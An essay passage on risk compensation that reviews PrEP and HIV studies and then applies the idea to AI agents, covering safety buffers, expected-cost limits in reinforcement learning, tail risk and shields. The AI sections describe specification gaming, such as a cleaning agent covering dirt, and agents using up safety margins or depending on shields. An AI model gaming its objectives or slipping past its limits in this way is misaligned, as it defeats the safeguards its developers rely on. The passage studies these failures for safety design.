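PROUD found 86% protection. By the break-even rule, men with that much protection would lose the whole benefit if they exposed themselves to HIV about seven times as often. The figure would be 2.8 times as often at 64% protection, the bottom of PROUD's margin of error, and a hundred times as often at 99%.

Few people could increase their exposure that much, but a smaller rise still cancels some of the protection. Ong, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, modelled a year of PrEP for 5,000 men at high risk in England. They assumed that risk compensation would increase infections by 20%, a figure they call arbitrary. Without PrEP, about 165 of the men would catch HIV that year.

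| Effectiveness | Infections if behaviour doesn't change | Infections after a 20% rise | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 59 (36% of 165) | 71 (43.2%) | 11% |
| 86% | 23 (14%) | 28 (16.8%) | 3% |

The model's assumption is cautious, because PROUD's results already include the effect of changed behaviour and the 20% comes on top of it. Even so, an offset far too small to cancel the health benefit could decide whether a health service considers an expensive medicine worth buying. Ong and colleagues estimate that PrEP costs £23,500 per extra year of healthy life if it is 64% effective, just above the £20,000 that they give as the usual threshold in England. If it is 86% effective, they estimate that it saves money.

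Effectiveness also varies widely between users, which an average doesn't show. In *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* (2017), Jenness, Sharma and colleagues used American data on how many tablets people actually take. The last column of the table applies the break-even rule to each group.

| Tablets per week | Share of users | Cut in risk per sex act | Exposure that cancels it |
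|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% | Any increase does harm |
| Fewer than 2 | 7% | 31% | 1.4 times the old level |
| 2 or 3 | 10% | 81% | 5 times |
| 4 or more | 62% | 95% | 20 times |

In a simulation of American men who have sex with men, PrEP prevented 33.3% of HIV infections over ten years if nobody changed their behaviour. If everyone with a prescription gave up condoms completely, including those who took no tablets, it prevented 25.4%. In this very pessimistic case, the changed behaviour cancelled 24% of the protection. If only people who took at least two tablets a week gave up condoms, PrEP prevented 33.9% of infections, so no protection was lost.

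Risk compensation is therefore most dangerous among people who have a PrEP prescription but rarely take the tablets. Jenness and colleagues expected these people to be the least likely to give up condoms. That seems right for someone who knows they have stopped taking PrEP, but less so for someone who takes an occasional tablet and thinks that is enough.

*Sustained effect of Scotland's HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis programme on transmission* (2026) uses Scottish records on 19,012 gay and bisexual men from July 2017 to March 2024 to examine what happened when the whole country offered PrEP.

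| PrEP status | HIV infections | Infections per 1,000 men per year |
|---|---|---|
| Never prescribed | 60 | 1.75 |
| Currently prescribed | 4 | 0.34 |
| Previously prescribed | 20 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for age, recent infections and other differences, men with a current prescription were 81% less likely to catch HIV than men who had never had one. Four infections is a small number, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 93%. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because doctors prescribe PrEP to men at high risk.

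These figures make it unlikely that riskier behaviour cancelled all of the protection. The men knew they were protected, and many had reason to take more risks, but they still caught HIV far less often. Men who had stopped PrEP were at about the same risk as men who had never taken it. If users had become much less careful and stayed that way after stopping, we would expect more infections among those who had stopped. But some people stop because they have entered a period of lower risk, which could hide such an effect.

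### Infections that PrEP doesn't prevent

PrEP protects against HIV but not against chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis, which condoms help to prevent. Someone who replaces condoms with PrEP can be much safer from HIV but more likely to catch one of these other infections. The break-even rule doesn't help with them, because PrEP provides no protection against them to use up, so any extra exposure adds harm. A belted driver who speeds up similarly endangers pedestrians, but with PrEP, part of the unprotected risk falls on the person taking it.

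In PROUD, 57% of men with PrEP had at least one bacterial infection during the trial, compared with 50% of men who were waiting for it. But the men with PrEP went to the clinic more often to collect their tablets, and were screened for infection an average of 4.2 times, compared with 3.6 for the men who were waiting. The difference in infections almost disappeared when McCormack and colleagues adjusted for the number of screens. A moderate increase is still possible within their margin of error.

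According to *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), Traeger and colleagues' 2018 review of open-label PrEP studies found no sign of risk compensation in early studies and partial support for a rise in infections in later ones. We would expect this pattern if people compensated more as they learned how well PrEP works. But most of these studies did not randomly assign people to PrEP, so the later users may have differed from the earlier ones.

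Von Schreeb and colleagues tried to find out whether PrEP users' sexual risk-taking increased before or after they started the tablets. They followed 1,326 users in the Copenhagen region from 2019 to 2022, using laboratory records of every test for chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis. The users had 35.3 infections per 100 people per year before starting PrEP and 81.2 while taking it.

Much of this increase came from more testing. PrEP users have regular check-ups, so the number of tests tripled, and these infections often cause no symptoms. After adjusting for age and testing, the researchers estimated a real increase of 35%. They also found infections had begun to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP, and concluded that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks.

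That plausibly explains why many people start PrEP, but the timing doesn't prove it. Danish doctors may prescribe PrEP to someone who has had a sexually transmitted infection in the last 24 weeks, or sex without a condom with more than one partner in the last 12 weeks. These rules select people with recent infections, so infections would rise just before people start PrEP even if their behaviour had not changed. When the researchers left out the six months before each person started, the estimated increase grew from 35% to 91%. They think the true increase is between the two.

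Some of the increase may have been real, because genital gonorrhoea rose from 4.8 to 8.3 cases per 100 people per year. It usually causes symptoms, so most people who catch it will get tested whether or not they take PrEP. PrEP might have caused the rise, or the men might have started PrEP because their lives had changed. The study had no comparison group to distinguish between these explanations.

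Von Schreeb and colleagues define risk compensation as a response that completely cancels any reduction in risk, which is closer to Wilde's risk homeostasis. Their results are good evidence against complete cancellation in HIV prevention, but they are compatible with partial cancellation.

More recent research is just as divided:

- *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) followed young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles. They reported about 2.5 more partners without a condom over six months when taking PrEP, but they didn't have more gonorrhoea or chlamydia.
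- *Retrospective analysis of sexually transmitted infections among people living with HIV* (2025), a Spanish study, cites a recent meta-analysis in which bacterial infections rose significantly after men started PrEP. It adds that other research has found the opposite.
- *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (2026) reviews research from West and Central Africa. In a study of four countries there, higher use of PrEP went with more anal sex without a condom.

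The Los Angeles result is the most informative of these because the researchers tested everyone every six months, whether or not they were taking PrEP, so extra testing in the study can't explain the pattern. The men apparently compensated, but infections didn't rise. One possible reason is that PrEP users also went for more tests elsewhere, so doctors could treat an infection before it spread. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite a model in which wide use of PrEP reduces other infections for this reason.

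If PrEP caused the whole 35% increase estimated in Denmark, 100 users would have about 12 extra bacterial infections each year. PrEP at 86% effectiveness would also prevent about three HIV infections among them if they faced the same HIV risk as the men in the English model. Antibiotics can usually cure the bacterial infections, whereas HIV requires lifelong treatment, so most people would probably accept that trade-off. It would be less favourable for men at low risk of HIV, because PrEP would prevent fewer HIV infections but might still lead to 12 extra bacterial ones.

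The extra infections would also be unevenly spread. In one analysis cited by Rojas Castro and colleagues, a quarter of PrEP users had more than three quarters of the sexually transmitted infections among all users. Clinics could therefore prevent much of the harm by focusing on a minority of users.

### Less fear as a benefit

Henderson argued against Peltzman that a driver who gets home sooner at the same risk as before is better off. The same argument applies to PrEP. Rojas Castro and colleagues complain that researchers have focused on risk compensation and neglected what PrEP users gain, including less fear of HIV and a more satisfying sex life. Someone who gives up condoms and is still less likely to catch HIV benefits from both the lower risk and the sex without condoms, but a researcher who measures only infections would count part of this as a loss.

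People who feel less afraid don't always take more risks. In interviews with people who took PrEP after the iPrEx trial, many described relief from a worry that had affected their whole lives. Some had planned to stop using condoms but didn't. Others had rarely used condoms, so there was little condom use for PrEP to replace. Rojas Castro and colleagues conclude that PrEP changed people's feelings more than their behaviour.

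Some people question whether this relief should count. In 2015, critics of a *Lancet HIV* editorial in favour of PrEP replied that decision-makers still had to consider people's own responsibility to use condoms and how much it matters to be free from fear during sex. Rojas Castro and colleagues regard such arguments as moral judgements about sex. They have a point, because few people would object to airbags on the grounds that drivers ought to be afraid. But a health service with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on relieving fear.

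The more serious reply is that the user's choice may harm other people. A user can knowingly accept a higher risk of syphilis, but may then infect a partner who doesn't know about that risk. A partner who wants to use a condom may also face more pressure to go without.

For HIV, the added risk to others seems to be small. In the simulation by Jenness and colleagues, the risk to men who weren't taking PrEP rose from 2.23 to 2.31 infections per 1,000 exposures when all PrEP users gave up condoms. That is an increase of about 4%, and the margins of error overlap. Unlike a seat belt, which does nothing for pedestrians, PrEP also protects the user's partners, because a user who doesn't catch HIV can't pass it on.

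In some versions of the simulation, PrEP users giving up condoms led to slightly fewer infections overall, because more of their partners then qualified for PrEP and many of them started taking it. This result depends on the assumption that 40% of the men who qualify will get the medicine. Where PrEP is expensive or hard to obtain, those partners would have the extra risk without the protection.

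People who don't take PrEP may also become less careful because they think HIV is now rarer or easier to avoid. Holt and Murphy call this *community-level* risk compensation. These people would be using up protection they don't have themselves, although they would benefit if fewer of their partners had HIV. According to Rojas Castro and colleagues, wider use of PrEP has so far increased protection for the community as a whole. That could change if many users stopped taking their tablets while others in the community still felt safe.

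### Vaccines, treatment and sunscreen

Most of the evidence on vaccines is weaker. Marcus and colleagues mention a small trial of an HIV vaccine in which participants had more insertive anal sex without a condom, but no more receptive sex, which carries the greatest risk of HIV. A larger vaccine trial found no increase in risky behaviour. In a survey in Los Angeles, 10% of people predicted that they would use condoms less after an HIV vaccination, but no HIV vaccine was available yet.

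Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Health Behaviours among Travellers Regarding Risk Compensation Following COVID-19 Vaccination*, surveyed 602 travellers at a railway station in Taizhou, China, in early 2022. Of the vaccinated travellers, 61% said they always wore a mask when travelling, compared with 52% of the unvaccinated. Vaccinated travellers also reported washing their hands more and spending less time on public transport than before vaccination.

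This is very weak evidence against risk compensation. Only 23 of the travellers were unvaccinated, so the figure of 52% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The travellers also had to remember how they behaved before vaccination, which for some was many months earlier. China's strict controls may have left them little room to compensate. Yang and colleagues cite a warning from a separate analysis that risk compensation could greatly reduce the benefit of Covid-19 vaccines, especially the less effective ones. The same conclusion follows from the break-even rule.

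Treatment for HIV mainly protects other people, because it makes someone who already has the virus less infectious. A person who gave up condoms because of it would be using up a partner's safety. Rojas Castro and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which the odds of sex without a condom were 27% lower among people receiving treatment than among those who weren't. This doesn't support the fear that treatment makes people careless about infecting others. It also doesn't show that treatment made them more cautious, because people who see a doctor regularly may be more careful to begin with.

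Many people put on sunscreen to stay in the sun longer, so using up the protection may be the whole purpose. Marcus and colleagues note that some researchers have used risk compensation to explain why sunscreen users have a higher risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. But people who burn easily have more reason to use sunscreen and are also more likely to get melanoma, so the link could exist even if sunscreen led nobody to stay out longer.

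## When an AI agent uses up a buffer and when the buffer holds

Drivers and PrEP users decide for themselves how much risk to accept, so researchers have to infer it from their behaviour. Developers can write down an AI agent's goal and limits. Researchers can then calculate how the agent should respond to a buffer and test the calculation in a simulator.

A delivery robot might earn more reward for shorter trips but have to stay off a lawn. If the shortest route crosses the lawn, the best permitted route runs along the edge of the grass, because a wider detour takes longer and earns less. If the shortest route goes nowhere near the lawn, the robot has no reason to approach the edge. Engineers call a limit *binding* when the agent could do better by breaking it, and agents that maximize a goal tend to end up at binding limits.

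Now suppose the developers also forbid a one-metre strip of pavement beside the grass. The robot will travel right up against this new limit, like the walker who follows a line two metres from the cliff, but the buffer is intact because the robot is still a metre from the grass. The robot uses up the buffer only if it ignores the new limit or responds to it by taking more risk in some other way.

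### An allowance for mistakes

A real robot can't follow a path exactly. Suppose its position varies around its aim in a bell curve with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 centimetres, so it is within 10 centimetres of its aim about two thirds of the time. If the developers tell it to aim 20 centimetres (2σ) short of the grass, it will stray onto the grass 2.3% of the time.

An engineer then fits a better sensor, which halves σ to 5 centimetres. The robot still aims 20 centimetres short, but this distance is now 4σ, so the robot strays onto the grass about 0.003% of the time.

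Other developers might let the robot be on the grass up to 2.3% of the time and reward it for short trips. With the old sensor, this robot also aims 20 centimetres short. With the new one, it aims 10 centimetres short, which is again 2σ, and strays onto the grass as often as before.

| Instruction | Time on the grass, old sensor | Time on the grass, new sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Aim 20 cm short of the grass | 2.3% | 0.003% |
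| Be on the grass at most 2.3% of the time | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The robot with the 2.3% allowance is designed to keep its risk at a target level, as Wilde thought drivers do, except that its developers chose the target. They may be happy with the new sensor because it shortens trips. But if they bought it to protect the lawn, the offset is 100% when measured by how often the robot strays, which hasn't changed. There may still be less damage, because when the robot strays, it now goes an average of 1.9 centimetres too far instead of 3.7.

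Moving the line can protect the grass even from this robot, but only if the 2.3% allowance applies to the new line and not to the grass itself. Suppose the developers draw the new line 10 centimetres before the grass. With the old sensor, the robot aims 20 centimetres short of the line, which is 30 centimetres (3σ) short of the grass, so it is on the grass about 0.13% of the time. With the new sensor, it aims closer to the line but is on the grass only about 0.003% of the time.

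A modest buffer can therefore make violations much rarer. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that larger safety margins also make violations exponentially rarer for agents that learn from recorded data, provided that the data respect the limit and the agent predicts accurately enough how much its actions will count towards that limit. The bell curve is also an assumption. If the robot's sensor occasionally fails and sends it a metre off course, another 10 centimetres will hardly help.

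### Harm with two causes

Suppose another robot can vary its speed, x, in kilometres per hour, and the number of hours it works each day, y. Every kilometre carries the same risk of hitting someone, so the harm is x times y, the distance it travels. The robot maximizes

ln x + ln y − xy/100

The logarithms represent the benefits of working faster and longer, which grow more slowly as x and y rise. The last term is a penalty for harm.

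Since ln x + ln y equals ln(xy), the robot's score depends only on the product xy. As xy grows, the benefit rises at a rate of 1/(xy) and the penalty at a rate of 1/100, so the score is highest when xy is 100. If the developers cap the speed at 10, the robot can reach this score by travelling at full speed for 10 hours. If they lower the cap to 5, it can reach the same score by travelling at full speed for 20 hours, and the harm is still 100.

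Now suppose a robot maximizes only ln x + ln y, with no term for harm. Its developers cap both its speed and its hours at 10, and it reaches both caps. When they lower the speed cap to 5, it can't compensate by working longer, so the harm falls to 50.

| Robot | Hours and harm, speed cap 10 | Hours and harm, speed cap 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price on harm, free to choose its hours | 10 hours, harm 100 | 20 hours, harm 100 |
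| No price on harm, hours capped at 10 | 10 hours, harm 100 | 10 hours, harm 50 |
| Price on harm, must recharge for 8 hours a day | 10 hours, harm 100 | 16 hours, harm 80 |
| Price on harm, extra hours lose their value faster | 10 hours, harm 100 | 14 hours, harm 71 |

The lower cap helps most with the robot whose objective leaves out harm. But without any caps, that robot would travel as fast and as long as it could, while the robot whose objective penalizes harm would still stop at 100. Developers who rely on caps alone have to think of everything that could cause harm.

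The last two rows show that even a robot with a penalty for harm may not offset the whole benefit. In the first of these, the robot has to recharge for 8 hours, so it runs out of time before harm returns to 100. In the last row, the value of an extra hour falls with the square of the hours worked, and the offset is 41%. The offset in the first row is complete because of the logarithms, which correspond to m = 1 in the earlier model of driving speed.

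### What makes a buffer hold

A buffer holds if it meets two conditions:

- It restricts what drives the harm.
- The agent has no free variable, something else it can still change, that could replace what the buffer takes away.

The speed cap meets the first condition in both examples, but it meets the second condition only when the hours are capped too. Keeler similarly pointed out that speed limits leave drivers free to accelerate and brake harder.

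A buffer can fail when the agent weighs total risk against other benefits. Such an agent uses the added safety to take more risk elsewhere, as the robot did by working 20 hours. A buffer also fails if the agent treats only the real line as binding. This could easily happen if the developers forbid the strip beside the lawn but penalize the robot in training only for touching the grass. The robot would then have no reason to treat the strip differently from the rest of the pavement.

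*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simple case in which a limit can't fail in either way. A simulated cleaner on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, earns points for covering up dirt as well as for removing it. Its score is the sum of its real cleaning and a cost that counts the covering. If the score is 4 and a hard cap holds the cost to 1, the real cleaning must be worth at least 3. The cleaner can't get round the cap, because the cap applies to the whole difference between the score and the real cleaning.

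The paper's experiments used a fixed penalty for covering rather than a hard cap, and a penalty only encourages the agent to keep harm low on average. Developers can also rarely measure the whole harm so exactly. For example, a developer who caps the number of files a coding agent may delete has not capped the damage it can do by editing files.

### Expected-cost limits

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers can also give it a cost, such as one point for every step it spends touching an obstacle. An expected-cost limit then requires the average total cost per episode, or run of the task, to stay at or below a set figure d. The agent's problem is to

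maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is its average total reward and J_C its average total cost.

A common way to train such an agent is to put a price λ on cost and have the agent maximize J_R − λ(J_C − d). The price isn't fixed. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it tends to rise when the agent breaks the limit and fall when it doesn't. A typical rule is

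new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets how quickly the price changes. If the limit is 25 and η is 0.01, an average cost of 35 raises the price by 0.1 and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The price stops changing only when the cost is exactly 25, or when the price has fallen to zero and the cost is still below 25.

This is the kind of thermostat Wilde had in mind. Suppose the limit binds and an agent touches obstacles 25 times per episode, at a cost of one point each. Engineers then pad the obstacles so that each contact does half as much harm. If they also halve the cost of a contact, the agent can touch obstacles 50 times and do as much harm as before. If they leave the cost at one point, it still touches them 25 times and does half the harm. The engineers therefore keep the benefit only if they don't lower the measured cost to account for the protection.

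Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that any ideal agent, meaning one that earns the most reward possible within its limit, uses exactly its whole allowance, d, when the limit binds. The limit binds when it rules out every policy (rule for choosing actions) that would otherwise earn the most reward.

The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the cost limit is 25, one policy has an average cost of 20, and another earns more reward but has an average cost of 100. An agent could follow the first policy in 15 of every 16 episodes and the second in the sixteenth. Its average cost would be (15 × 20 + 100)/16 = 25, which is within the limit, and it would earn more reward than by following the first policy alone. The first policy therefore can't be the best permitted one.

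The theorem implies that lowering the limit works, at least for average cost. An ideal agent with a limit of 10 will average 10 instead of 25 if the limit binds. But real training may not find the best policy, so a trained agent could end up on either side of the limit.

### Where trained agents' costs settle

Early experiments often used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used two of these tasks and two from a similar collection to test whether agents learn better if the limit on safety violations starts loose. In one task, a drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. At first it committed nearly as many violations as an agent with no limit, but the number fell gradually to the limit as the training method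 tightened it.

Across the four tasks, the agents ended up within the limit or very close to it, so a period with a looser limit didn't make them take much more risk in the long run. In another task, Xu and colleagues set the limit close to the average cost of an unrestricted agent, so it hardly restricted the agent. That agent eventually performed about as well as the unrestricted one.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested agents in six tasks built on the video game Doom. In Armament Burden, for example, an agent collects weapons and incurs a cost for carrying too many. The table shows average costs on the easiest level for five of the tasks. PPOLag adjusts the penalty for cost as described above, and PPOPID does the same with a more elaborate controller.

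| Task | No limit | Fixed price on cost | PPOLag | PPOPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 109.3 | 3.7 | 52.4 | 49.8 |
| Volcanic Venture | 172.9 | 5.4 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Remedy Rush | 52.4 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 41.1 | 24.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 14.3 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Without a limit, costs varied widely between tasks. With a limit, they clustered around 50 in two tasks and around 5 in the other three, and Tomilin and colleagues report that PPOLag followed the limits closely. The agents trained with a fixed penalty on cost settled at other levels, because their training didn't specify how much total cost was acceptable.

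Maps of where the PPOPID agent went during training in Remedy Rush show that it first moved at random, then pursued rewards unsafely, and then became so cautious that it barely moved. Finally, it learned to earn high rewards while staying within its allowance.

Tomilin and colleagues also raised and lowered the limit for PPOLag on the easiest level. The cost rose and fell with the limit, and the agent earned less reward under tighter limits. This is good evidence that tightening a limit reduces the measured cost, even though the agent still incurs cost up to the new limit. It doesn't show that total harm falls, because an agent might cause more of some harm that the cost doesn't count.

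Agents don't always go up to the limit. On the hardest level of Armament Burden, PPOPID's average cost was only 34. The unrestricted agent had a cost of 118 but earned less reward, so carrying more probably had little benefit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which several agents jointly control a simulated four-legged robot. The cost never exceeded the limit of 25, and the penalty weight never rose above zero. In another task, the penalty weight rose while the cost was over the limit and fell once the cost was back below it.

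Costs also swing around the limit instead of settling on it. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute this to the penalty on costs adjusting too slowly. The agent breaks the limit while the penalty is too low, and the penalty may then keep rising after it is high enough to stop this, making the agent too cautious. Wilde described a similar delay in people, who take time to notice that the roads have become safer or more dangerous. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) tested limits of 1.5 and 2.0 and found that its agents' average costs were often below the limit late in training, though some tasks still had spikes and breaches.

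An agent may also leave part of its risk allowance unused because its training method is inefficient. Fan and colleagues compared their method with two others on a task in which a simulated robot heads for a goal while avoiding hazards. Agents trained with the other two methods settled well inside the limit, while theirs stayed close to it and earned more reward. Their method deliberately increases risk-taking when it is too low, whereas the usual penalty on risk can only fall to zero.

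The comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that developers shouldn't count on unused allowance as a buffer. Fan and colleagues treat unused allowance as a shortfall to correct, which makes sense if the limit is already as strict as it needs to be. Developers who want an agent to stay further from harm need to set a lower limit, because a better training method could lead the agent to use its full allowance.

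### Safe on average

An expected-cost limit restricts the average cost but not how cost is spread between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average of 10 is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. The mixed policy in the proof also averages 25, but if the cost of each of its two policies doesn't vary between episodes, the worst tenth of its episodes average 70.

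Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard training methods on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten most costly. The table gives some of their results.

| Task and method | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
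| PointGoal1, CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal1, PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointButton1, FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointGoal2, SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |

In this first set of tests, the worst tenth had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO on PointGoal1 was "safe on average", and it earned little reward. The other agents also exceeded the limit on average, often reaching at least twice the limit. This conflicts with the idea that trained agents settle at the limit. Shorter training may partly explain this, since these agents trained for 1 million steps and the Doom agents for 500 million, but the tasks also differed.

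Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of method to control the worst episodes, including showing the agent how much of its allowance remained and basing the penalty on its worst recent episodes instead of its average. None worked on PointGoal1. As the methods penalized cost more heavily, reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the agent has to go to do its task, which would make it hard to penalize the danger without also discouraging the task.

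The researchers had more success with locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body moves forward and incurs a cost for every step above a speed limit. In one comparison, they trained agents with an internal cost limit of 25, 10 or 5, then tested whether the cost stayed within 25 in the worst tenth of episodes. Some agents trained with the lower limits passed this test and still earned substantial reward. One method passed on both bodies tested, and another passed on only one.

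This experiment comes closest to testing whether a buffer works. The agents had the stricter limit in training, so they had no reason to use up the distance between 10 and 25. Speed was also the only source of cost, so an agent could avoid it by slowing down. But each result comes from a single training run, and training runs can differ greatly. Training agents to avoid high predicted costs can also control the worst episodes. On one body, agents trained this way averaged a reward of 2,868 over three runs and had no cost, while the successful agent with a lower limit earned 1,693.

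In another test, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 while keeping the penalty per unit of cost fixed. With one, four and eight hazards, the agent earned about the same reward, but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. The agent let cost rise because a fixed penalty rate doesn't become stricter as total cost increases, whereas a driver would probably slow down if there were eight times as many obstacles. There was only one training run for each number of hazards, and the run with two hazards didn't fit the pattern.

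### Limits on the next action

To prevent episodes with very high costs, developers can limit the cost of each episode or action instead of the average cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) gives the agent a budget that shrinks as it incurs costs. If the agent starts with 25 and has used 20, it may take an action only if it could then continue in a way that keeps its expected future cost within the remaining 5. The agent becomes more cautious as its budget runs down. Simply subtracting past costs doesn't work in an unpredictable environment, so the paper uses a different budget update for that case.

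Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the remaining budget into a limit on the next action:

limit on the next action = remaining budget / remaining steps

A shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, enforces this limit. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the first action may use at most 0.025. If the agent has used 20 after 500 steps, the limit falls to 0.01. If it has used nothing, the limit rises to 0.05, so a careful start lets the agent take more risk later. The agent can't exceed the total budget, but it could use most of it in a single dangerous action near the end. Tomashevskiy's full method also tightens the limit in heavy or rapidly changing traffic, which makes such an action less likely in those conditions.

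In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The agent had trained without the shield and didn't learn while using it, so it couldn't compensate by proposing riskier actions.

In tests with moderate changes in traffic, the smallest distance to other cars or to unsafe boundaries also fell in every task, for example from 25.4 to 19.8 when merging. If Tomashevskiy had measured only distance, as Aranguren and colleagues did on the streets of Paris, the shield would have seemed to make driving more dangerous. Collisions are the better measure, and they became much rarer because the shield let cars drive closer together only where it classified this as safe.

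## Whether trained agents come to depend on their safeguards

If a shield blocks every unsafe action while an AI agent is being trained, the agent never experiences the consequences of those actions, so it may not learn to avoid them. It would then be safe only while the shield is on. A driver has to know about a seat belt to compensate for it, but an agent can become more dangerous in this way without knowing that the shield exists or wanting to take risks.

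Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf by going round a loading dock, which earns 5 points, or by cutting across the edge, which earns 10. A robot that cuts across falls off one time in five and loses 100 points instead of earning 10. Cutting across therefore earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points on average, and a robot that trains without a shield soon stops doing it.

With a shield that sends the robot round the dock whenever it tries to cut across, both choices earn 5 points, so the robot has no reason to prefer the safe one. If someone later switches the shield off and the robot picks between the two at random, it will average −3.5 points and fall off in one trip out of ten.

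What the robot learns depends on how the shield works. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two designs. One removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never tries them and can only guess their value. The other lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. This can bias learning, because the agent may credit the unsafe action with the safe action's result, as the warehouse robot did. Drivers with antilock brakes can come to misjudge snow in much the same way.

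This kind of dependence does harm only when the shield fails. The offset could be zero for years before that, so measuring it in normal use would miss the dependence.

### Snake with the shield off

The clearest evidence of dependence comes from an experiment with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained an agent to steer one snake through a maze of corridors. The agent could win by eating all its apples before its opponent did, or by cutting the other snake off, which required getting close to it and so gave the agent a reason to take risks. At each crossing, a safeguard called a shield calculated how likely each corridor was to lead to a collision in the next few moves, and blocked the dangerous ones.

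The researchers trained four agents. The first had no shield, and the second had a strict shield that blocked any move with more than about a 1% risk of collision. The third also had the strict shield, and the fourth had a permissive one that blocked only moves with a risk above 50%. The third and fourth agents also lost 100 points, the same as for losing a game, for every move the shield blocked at a crossing, even if they would not have chosen it. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 with no shield.

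| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield | Wins lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked actions | 925 | 741 | 184 |

The way the agent had been trained hardly mattered with the shield on, but the agent trained without a shield did best with it off. The strict shield prevented every collision in these tests, so the last column shows roughly how many games each agent lost by crashing with the shield off. Separate counts also showed fewer collisions for the agent trained without a shield.

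The penalties helped less than one might expect. An agent that has learned that each blocked move is penalized as heavily as losing a game should avoid those moves even when the shield is off. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early, for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later. An unshielded agent lost points for the crash itself, which may be easier to learn from. Another possible reason is that the shielded agents had never been in the positions that follow a dangerous move, so they had no practice at recovering from a mistake.

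Habitual helmet wearers in Oslo rode more slowly when researchers took their helmets away. The Snake agents couldn't adjust like this, because they saw only the map, the snakes and the apples, and had no way to detect that the shield was off.

A shield can make an agent safer even if the agent comes to depend on it. If the shield fails in a share q of games, then on the rough count above, the agent trained with the strict shield would lose 208q games per 1,000 to crashes, while an agent that never had a shield would lose 43. The shielded agent is safer as long as the shield fails in fewer than 43/208, or about 21%, of games. An agent that trained without a shield and then got one would be safer still, losing 43q games per 1,000. But it would have to learn from real collisions, which is acceptable in a computer game but not for a car on a public road.

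### Sudden and gradual removal

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried two ways of getting agents to manage without their shields. The agents moved around small grids in six tasks, such as reaching an exit without meeting a patrolling robot, and could see only part of what was happening. Some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes before the researchers abruptly switched it off. For others, the probability that the shield was active fell gradually from 1 towards 0, so they met the consequences of their mistakes a few at a time.

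The table shows the number of episodes in which an agent broke the safety rule, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually worked far better than removing it suddenly. Even agents that lost it suddenly ended up safer than agents that never had one, which is the opposite of the result in Snake.

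The most likely explanation is that Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning for up to 4,000 episodes after removing the shield, whereas the Snake agents had to play without a shield or further training. The grid tasks were also so hard that an unshielded agent seldom reached the goal by chance; in one, random moves succeeded about 1% of the time. The shield kept the agent alive long enough to learn the task, and an agent that knows a good route to the exit is less likely to wander into danger.

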